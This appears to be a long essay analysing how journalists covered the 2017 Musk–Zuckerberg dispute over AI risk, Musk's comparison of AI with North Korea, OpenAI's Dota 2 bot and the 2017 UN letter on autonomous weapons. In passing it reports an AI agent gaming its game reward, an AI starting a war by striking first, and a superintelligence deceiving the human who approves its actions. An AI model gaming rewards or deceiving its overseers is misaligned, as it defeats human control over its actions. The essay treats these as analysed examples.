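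The label "killer robots" now covered three things: autonomous weapons, robots killing people in the street, and a hostile superintelligence. These need different remedies. An autonomous weapon can be dangerous while doing exactly what its owner wants, it needs only narrow AI, and governments could ban it by treaty. Musk worried that a superintelligence might do what nobody wanted, which a weapons ban would not prevent. The confusion grew in August, when Musk signed another letter about autonomous weapons.

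The coverage invented little and was arguably fair to what the two men said. Its main fault was leaving out Musk's reasons. Musk picked the most lurid image in his speech, and Zuckerberg had asked how people who wanted to slow AI down could do so "in good conscience". Musk then judged Zuckerberg's understanding without giving a reason, and when a follower asked him for arguments, he promised a movie. Reporters accurately called this a spat. But Musk's reasons were easy to find, in a speech he had given ten days earlier and in an essay he had recommended in the same thread.

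### A personal fight and a science-fiction plot

Reporters treated the dispute as entertainment. Samuelson's article begins "Popcorn, please" and calls the tweet Musk's "latest punch". City AM gave the two men an award for "geekiest fight of the year" and put Musk in the blue corner. Solon called it "the world's nerdiest fight" and traced it to an earlier grievance. In September 2016, a SpaceX rocket had exploded with a satellite aboard that Facebook planned to use to bring internet access to parts of Africa, and Zuckerberg had written that he was "deeply disappointed". She ends by telling Zuckerberg that it is his move.

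Readers of a feud story want to know who won, which a good insult can settle without showing who was right. The feud framing leaves out each man's reasons and makes two chief executives stand for everybody with an opinion about AI. In *NYTimes*, an email to a technology mailing list, Berninger (2018) objected that the New York Times "pretends" in its article that the feud anchors the two sides of the AI debate. He said both men preach the same "Singularity", the idea of a point at which machines overtake people. That was a poor description of Zuckerberg's views at the time, since he had said that better machine perception would not make computers better thinkers. But Berninger was right that two businessmen do not cover the range of opinion. Brooks thought that both the danger and the technology were remote, and Walsh wanted immediate regulation of the AI that already existed.

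Reporters used science fiction to explain the fight quickly. Solon wrote that Musk feared a "Terminator-style robot uprising", and City AM mentioned Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Reuters said that machines overthrowing humanity is a common theme in science fiction, then reported that Musk thought the danger was "not so imaginary".

The comparison leaves out how the harm would come about. Skynet is hostile to humans, whereas the system in Musk's example to the governors provokes a war only to raise the value of defence investments. Metz gave a real example of the same kind of failure, on a very small scale. OpenAI had trained a system to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game, and it won points by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. This is much closer to Musk's argument than a robot with a gun,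 although a boat in a game is still far from a danger to civilisation.

### A distraction from present harms

The Verge's article, in the copy on TechYes, took neither man's side. It argued that Musk and Zuckerberg were both "missing the point", because AI already posed dangers that had nothing to do with a doomsday machine:

- It could amplify racist and sexist prejudice.
- It could put millions of people out of work and increase inequality.
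- Authoritarian governments could use it as a tool of control.

The Verge quoted Domingos's comment to Wired about "real vs. imaginary dangers" for support. It also criticised Zuckerberg, arguing that looking only at AI's benefits was as limited as looking only at the threat.

The Verge's report was the most informative of the short ones, and its list of harms has held up well. But it separated the two kinds of danger too neatly. Musk had talked to the governors about job losses as well as extinction, so he agreed with his critics about that harm. The report also didn't address whether he was right about superintelligence. A danger that does not exist yet may still be worth preparing for, and The Verge dismissed this one as "sci-fi speculation" without discussing the essay it had just told readers about.

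The frame rests on the psychological claim that people who worry about extinction will worry less about bias or unemployment. Researchers have since tested that claim.

### Two executives protecting their brands

In the essay that Nextgov reprinted, Bogost doubted that the two men were debating AI at all. He thought the term "artificial intelligence" had become so overused that it was almost meaningless, which let powerful people give it whatever meaning suited them. Rappers and reality-television stars feud in public because their income depends on their image. Bogost thought the same was now true of technology executives, and that Musk and Zuckerberg were "peacocking their personal identities" to serve their future interests.

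He explained why their interests led them to opposite positions. Musk's companies made rockets, cars and tunnels, and admirers compared him to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man in Marvel's comics. If intelligent machines threaten humanity, someone must build industrial solutions, and Musk looks like the person to build them. Zuckerberg's business was text, images and video on a screen. He needed billions of users to feel that software was friendly, especially after the controversy over Facebook's influence on the 2016 election, so he could not risk suggesting that computers were inherently dangerous.

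The account of Zuckerberg is persuasive, because fear of AI would plainly have been bad for Facebook. For Musk, the best evidence is Neuralink, a company Bogost does not name, which gave Musk a commercial interest in a remedy for the danger he was warning about. At a conference in January 2017, Musk was asked how society could best live alongside superintelligence, and he answered that people needed a direct connection between their brains and their machines. Metz reports that a few months later Musk unveiled Neuralink, a start-up with $100 million in backing, to build one.

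Still, the theory is too flexible. If Musk had been cheerful about AI, Bogost could have said that he was promoting Tesla's self-driving cars. Musk had also asked for a regulator that could halt every company, which might have included his own. And in November 2014 he had argued with Zuckerberg about AI at a private dinner. Bogost could not have known about the dinner, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the two were not debating ideas. Even if both men were protecting their brands, one of them could still have been right about AI.

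### The New York Times article of 2018

Eleven months after the tweet, Metz retold the story at length. The online headline included "Feud Over Killer Robots", and the print edition of 10 June 2018 had "Moguls and Killer Robots". The words "killer robots" do not appear in the article, which is mostly about superintelligence. But Metz also mentions a Pentagon contract that more than 4,000 Google employees had protested, and adds that new autonomous weapons "can't be far away", so "killer robots" could refer to either superintelligence or autonomous weapons.

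Metz's article is the best of the ten on what AI experts thought. It describes a panel at the January 2017 conference where nine speakers were asked whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes. Musk answered last and said no, and the audience laughed because everyone knew he believed otherwise. Metz also obtained a recording of a March 2018 debate between Brooks and the writer Sam Harris. Harris warned that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe, and Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up."

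Metz still organizes the article around the feud, and this leads him to omit an important fact. He goes from the dinner in 2014 to the barbecue in 2017 without mentioning Musk's speech to the governors, and he never uses the word "regulation". Zuckerberg's remark therefore seems to continue an old argument between the two men. In fact, Zuckerberg was answering a viewer's question about a recent interview, and Musk had just called for regulation.

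Metz shows that the two men's positions were closer than a feud suggests. On a Tesla earnings call in 2018, Musk scolded the news media for neglecting the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent, the same argument Zuckerberg had made at the barbecue. Metz found this "remarkable" in someone who called AI a danger to humanity. Musk's two views are easier to reconcile if he was thinking of narrow AI when he defended self-driving cars and of superintelligence when he warned of danger. Zuckerberg also moved a little toward Musk's position, telling Congress in April 2018 that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

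### What research has found about AI in the news

Stories about killer robots were not typical of AI news. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, and 12% referred to Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That is a large share for one person, although some of those articles may have been about his cars.

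The study also found that 33% of sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. The institute's press release describes this as a third of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, explains that it is a third of sources. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior staff. The feud was typical AI news in that respect, since it was between two chief executives and most reporters did not interview a professor. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that AI coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. Technologists who complained that the press was obsessed with killer robots were generalising from a minority of stories.

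By the time of the barbecue in July 2017, people had associated AI with existential risk for more than two years, so the press did not create the association. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) traced it using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. The study found that the risks people associated with AI were mostly existential, and that this idea became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Because there had been no actual disaster, it concluded that public statements by experts had spread the idea. Musk gave his warning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, which fits the timing, but the dates alone cannot separate his influence from that of others.

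Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant read five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

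Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no such effect in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

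Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias. But they measured only what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so their results don't settle whether a focus on superintelligence leaves newspapers less space for discrimination, or politicians less attention for it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and reached a compatible conclusion. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for a foundation, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

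Later coverage has focused more on other risks than on extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, existential risks came fifth of six categories, well behind harms to society and to legal rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the risks reporters wrote about varied by country, except for privacy and security. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies took a cautious tone and wrote more about current effects than speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, which is a reason to regret that most reporters left out independent researchers in 2017.

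None of these studies measured the effect of the exchange between Musk and Zuckerberg, and no other study appears to have. The closest evidence is a University of Nottingham blog's count of more than 2,000 English-language news items about AI and existential risk since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017. The blog's author attributes the rise to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern. The feud may have contributed, but a yearly count cannot isolate the effect of one tweet.

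## The August tweets and the comparison with North Korea

Musk sounded more moderate a week after his reply to Zuckerberg. On a Tesla earnings call on Wednesday 2 August, he said that governments should have "insight" into anything that puts the public at risk, so that they can understand it before deciding on appropriate rules. He said that AI had great benefits and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing it, and he called reports to the contrary a "straw man". Korosec (2017) reported the remarks on 4 August in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* and described them as an attempt to "dial things back a bit".

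Musk's complaint was partly fair, because Zuckerberg had spoken of people "arguing against AI", which Musk had not done. But Musk had told the governors that a regulator should be able to halt every company until its work was safe, and he did not repeat that on the call. Nine days later, he returned to the subject on Twitter in much stronger language.

### The tweets of 11 August

Late on Friday 11 August, Musk tweeted that anyone who was not concerned about AI safety, meaning the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, should be. He said AI posed "Vastly more risk than North Korea". Many embedded copies of the tweet are dated 12 August, probably because they use a time zone where it was already Saturday. He attached a photograph of a poster with a slogan about machines winning in the end. Sulleyman (2017) pointed out in *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial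 intelligence* that the poster is about gambling.

Musk made the comparison while tension between the United States and North Korea was rising. The Hill's *Elon Musk* (2017) reported that North Korea had said that week it could fit nuclear warheads on its missiles. On Tuesday President Donald Trump promised to answer further threats with "fire and fury", and North Korea responded by threatening to strike Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, in mid-August. Scripps News' *Elon Musk Says AI Poses More Risk Than North Korea* described this as a threat to fire missiles near Guam, which would have been less serious than an attack on the island but could still have started a war.

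Musk posted three other tweets on the same theme. He boasted that OpenAI was the first to beat the world's best players in competitive esports, at a game far more complex than chess or Go. He argued that governments should regulate AI as they do cars, planes, food, drugs and everything else that endangers the public, even though nobody likes being regulated. He blamed the failure to see the danger on people so sure of their own intelligence that they could not imagine anyone outdoing them. He named nobody, but this last tweet resembled his earlier remark about Zuckerberg.

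The regulation tweet is simpler and weaker than his argument to the governors. It uses almost the same list he had used in July to show how AI was different, this time to argue that AI should be treated like everything else. The two arguments are compatible, since both conclude that AI should be regulated. But car and drug regulators rely heavily on crashes and trials, and the tweet doesn't indicate what a regulator would do about a machine that nobody has built.

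### What the Dota 2 bot had done

The game was Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and each player controls a "hero". On 11 August a program built by OpenAI beat Danil Ishutin, a former world champion known as Dendi, 2–0 on the main stage of the game's biggest tournament. Dendi gave up the second game after the program got an early kill, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player*.

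The match was one against one. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) acknowledged the same day that the full game is far harder, with teams that have to cooperate and about a hundred heroes to choose from. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* listed further advantages for the bot. Both sides had to play the same hero, Shadow Fiend, whose attacks depend on exact timing and placement. The bot also received data such as the distance between characters directly from the game.

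In *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, OpenAI disputed the idea that it had set up the match to favor the bot. It explained that some tournaments include one-on-one games, that it had used the standard rules for them, and that the bot acted about as often as a person. It had designed the bot's data to cover only what human players can see. Both accounts can be right, because a person can see how far away an opponent is but has to estimate the distance, which the bot receives as a number.

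The bot had learned mainly through self-play, playing against copies of itself and improving from the results. On 8 July it barely beat a semi-professional tester for the first time, and a month later it was beating leading professionals. People also chose a few dozen sets of items it could buy and trained its opening moves separately.

The bot could also be beaten. On 7 August a professional called Pajkatt won one game out of three by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added his purchases to the bot's list. Visitors to the tournament played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found several ways to win. One was to lead its computer-controlled soldiers on a chase around the map until its undefended tower fell. The bot played very well in situations it had practised but could fail in others.

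Musk's boast needs qualifying because, although Dota 2 may be more complex than chess or Go, the bot had not played the full game, which OpenAI itself called "an ocean of complexity" by comparison. OpenAI (2018) reported that a team of five of its bots was beating amateur teams by June 2018, though the games were still restricted.

The bot was narrow AI, so its victory was weak evidence that AI was more dangerous than a nuclear-armed state. But Musk had a reason to take it seriously. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told him in an email that self-play was a "key path" to general AI. He reasoned that opponents who improve together always give each other a harder problem, so the only solution is to become more intelligent "without bound". The email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, explains why a video game might have alarmed Musk, but at the time his followers saw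 only the boast and the poster.

### Which risk is greater

One way to test the comparison is to work out expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The probabilities and death tolls here are invented to show the arithmetic and are not forecasts:

- Suppose that a Korean war has a 1% chance of starting in any given year and would kill 1 million people. That makes 10,000 expected deaths a year.
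- Suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 7.5 billion people at some time in the next century. That makes 7.5 million expected deaths over the century, or 75,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly.

The AI disaster has a 0.001% chance of happening each year, so the war is 1,000 times more likely. But the AI disaster would kill 7,500 times as many people, so its expected deaths are 7.5 times as high. Someone who accepted these numbers could agree with Musk and still think the war was much more likely.

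The ranking is easy to reverse:

| Invented assumptions | War: expected deaths a year | AI: expected deaths a year | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,000 | 75,000 | AI |
| AI disaster has a 0.01% chance over the century | 10,000 | 7,500 | War |
| Only the next year counts, and an AI disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance in it | 10,000 | 7.5 | War |
| War has a 10% chance this year because of the crisis | 100,000 | 75,000 | War |
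| War kills 2.1 million people | 21,000 | 75,000 | AI |

The time horizon matters because it is unrealistic to spread the risk from AI evenly over the century. No AI system of 2017 could have killed everyone, so almost all of the danger lay in later decades, after somebody had built a superintelligence. An official deciding what to do about Guam that weekend could reasonably look only at the next year, but a government deciding whether to set up an AI agency had good reason to look much further ahead.

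The AI probability matters just as much. If the war is assumed to cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, AI is the greater risk only if its chance of killing everyone over the century is above about 0.013%, or one in 7,500. Judging by the survey by Grace and colleagues, many researchers would have given a higher figure. But nobody had a reliable way to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

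The figure of 1 million deaths is within the range of published estimates for a Korean war. The Dupuy Institute's *The CRS Casualty Estimates* (2017) quotes a report to the US Congress that estimated 30,000 to 300,000 deaths in the first days, even without nuclear weapons. 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017) calculated that nuclear strikes on those two cities could kill up to 2.1 million people, the figure in the last row of the table. The comparison with AI depends mostly on the probability of an AI disaster and on how far ahead to look, so better estimates of the death toll would not settle it. Musk gave neither a probability nor a time frame.

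On 12 July Sutskever had written privately to Musk that, given the right algorithm, there might be enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", another name for general AI, in as little as four years. He expected that finding the algorithm would take two to four years more. If Musk believed this, he may have expected general AI in less than a decade. But Sutskever was overconfident about other things in the email, such as his prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which it was not.

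### The tweets of 4 September

Musk returned to the comparison on 4 September, the day after North Korea's sixth nuclear test. He was responding to an article about Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, who had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) reproduces five of his tweets. In them he argued that:

- competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war;
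- an AI might start that war itself, if it decided that striking first was the likeliest way to win;
- governments would seize companies' AI at gunpoint if they had to;
- North Korea would not launch a nuclear missile, because South Korea, the United States and China would invade and end the regime;
- North Korea should rank low as a "civilizational existential risk", because it had no alliances that would draw the world into a war.

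The last tweet is the best evidence of what Musk meant in August. He was ranking threats by whether they could end civilisation, and by that standard a war that killed 2 million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential risk. This makes the August comparison much easier to defend, although he wrote the last tweet three weeks later and may have refined his position in the meantime.

Musk's claim about alliances was too confident. A 1961 treaty still bound China to help North Korea if another country attacked it. He was probably right that China would not defend a regime that launched a nuclear missile first, but a war could also have begun with an American strike.

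The September tweets are less clear than Musk's July remarks about what the danger from AI is. In July he had mostly described machines that escape human control. In September he also described a race between governments, which could lead to war even if every machine did what its owner wanted. An AI that strikes first falls between these two dangers, because it would be pursuing its country's goal in a way its leaders had not chosen. Musk called the race the most likely cause of a world war, but that doesn't show how likely he thought such a war was, and he still gave no probability or date.

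Not all of the coverage kept Musk's uncertainty. Futurism reported that he believed an AI would start the war, but he had written only that one might. KTLA, which ran a CNN story, was more careful and wrote that he had "speculated" about it.

### How reporters handled the comparison

The Independent's headline on Sulleyman's story said people were "far more likely to be killed" by AI than by nuclear war with North Korea. Musk had written about risk, which can mean how likely something is, how bad it would be, or both together, and he had not said that anyone was more likely to be killed.

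The headline is less wrong than it looks. An average person's chance of being killed is expected deaths divided by the population. On the first set of invented numbers, that is one in 100,000 a year for AI and one in 750,000 for the war, so the headline would be true. But it would be false for someone living in Seoul, and false for everyone if only the next year counted. Most readers in the middle of a missile crisis were surely thinking about the near future.

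The Daily Caller News Foundation (2017) made the opposite mistake. It first reported that Musk considered AI "as great a threat" as North Korea, but in the next paragraph quoted him calling it a vastly greater one. It also suggested that the tweets "could amount to a publicity stunt" for OpenAI. That suggestion deserved more careful reporting, but the article called OpenAI an "anti-AI" group and credited it with creating a game about deploying military forces.

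Other outlets did mention Musk's connection to the bot. Sulleyman noted that Musk had founded OpenAI, as did Segarra (2017) in *Elon Musk*. Scripps News remarked that Musk was nervous about AI "but not enough to stop developing it".

Messages that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Musk had a larger interest than reporters could have known. On 13 July 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that he and Musk had agreed to announce the bot around the time of the tournament. At 9:17 p.m. on the day of the match, Musk emailed colleagues that it was time for OpenAI's next step and that "this is the triggering event". According to OpenAI, he meant turning it into a for-profit company, though this does not appear in the published part of the email. By 4 September, the day of the tweets about world war, he was insisting on owning more than half of the new company.

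OpenAI chose which messages to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection is not neutral. The messages show that he helped plan the publicity for the match, and the boast was plainly part of it. The warning is harder to explain as publicity. Musk had called AI an existential threat in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and a company seeking investors does not obviously gain from the claim that its field is more dangerous than North Korea.

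### Objections and a defence

According to Sulleyman, several Twitter users objected that nuclear war might wipe out humanity before AI could. This is a good reason not to neglect nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker point about North Korea, whose small arsenal could have ended civilisation only if its use drew in countries with much larger ones.

Finlay and Cianciolo (2017) argued in *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is* that nothing AI could do in the short term would be worse than a nuclear war between North Korea and the United States, which would kill millions. They thought the long term was less clear, but their main fear was that people would gradually hand their decisions over to machines. That would be a serious loss, but it could happen without killing anyone, so it does little to support Musk's ranking of AI above North Korea.

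The word "vastly" is the hardest part to defend. It implies that AI would still be the greater risk under most reasonable assumptions, but cutting one invented probability tenfold is enough to reverse the result. Musk also didn't need to present the two dangers as competing, since governments can deter North Korea and study AI at the same time. Posting a joke poster during a nuclear crisis made it easy to dismiss him as flippant.

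The best defence of the comparison is that Musk was talking about existential risk over the long term. A country can recover from a terrible war, but extinction is permanent, and a count of expected deaths leaves out everyone who would have been born later. North Korea's leaders also had a strong reason not to attack, since they expected to be destroyed if they did, while nobody knew how to deter a superintelligence. Presidents, generals and diplomats were already working on North Korea, but no US agency had the job of preventing an AI catastrophe. The comparison makes sense if Musk wanted to draw attention to a neglected danger, but it depends on the danger being real, and his tweets offered no argument for that.

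### The letter to the United Nations

Nine days after the North Korea tweet, on 20 August (21 August in Melbourne), Toby Walsh released an open letter about a different danger, autonomous weapons. Musk was one of the 116 founders of robotics and AI companies who signed it. Walsh had organised the letter, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* credits him with collecting the signatures. The NZ Herald nevertheless reported that Musk and "a leading Sydney robotics expert" had coordinated the release.

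Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is addressed to the countries that belong to that treaty, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Those countries had agreed in December 2016 to set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons, but had cancelled its first meeting because a few of them had not paid their dues. The founders asked the group to work hard at preventing an arms race, protecting civilians and avoiding instability. They ended by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not use the word "ban", which appeared only in the headlines.

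The press widely reported that the letter called for a ban. Fortune said that Musk and AI experts had called for a "Total Ban on Robotic Weapons". The Washington Times (2017) reported that the letter urged the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. IEEE Spectrum printed the whole letter under the headline *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which the letter did not support. Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, called similar headlines in the Guardian and the Washington Post "misleading".

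The claim that the founders demanded a ban had a basis in the press release from Walsh's university, which said they were urging the United Nations to "ban their use internationally". Fortune's own article noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that he personally thought a ban was likely the best solution, and Musk had signed the 2015 letter, which did call for one. It was therefore accurate to say that Musk had supported a ban, though not that 116 founders had just demanded one.

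The difference matters because the vagueness was probably deliberate. A commentary in The Cipher Brief argued that the signatories agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Armies have used homing weapons since the Second World War, and there was no accepted definition of an autonomous weapon, so it was unclear what a treaty would forbid. Even Ryan Gariepy, who signed first and supported a ban, told IEEE Spectrum he had found no technical feature that would let an inspector tell a fully autonomous weapon from a partly autonomous one.

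VentureBeat (2017) mocked the "hysterics" over killer robots but made its own mistake. It reported that Musk hoped to form a committee, when governments had already agreed to create it.

The letter was about autonomous weapons, not superintelligence. Gariepy contrasted these weapons, which he considered close to being built, with other AI that "still remain in the realm of science fiction". Walsh said that in the short term he worried "more about stupid AI than smart AI", because armies would let machines make life-and-death decisions when the machines were too limited to make them lawfully. Most critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" and do not fear a robot uprising, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*.

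A drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is much less dangerous if a person has to approve each attack. That rule would offer little protection from a superintelligence, which might deceive the person giving approval or do its damage without weapons, as Musk had warned the governors.
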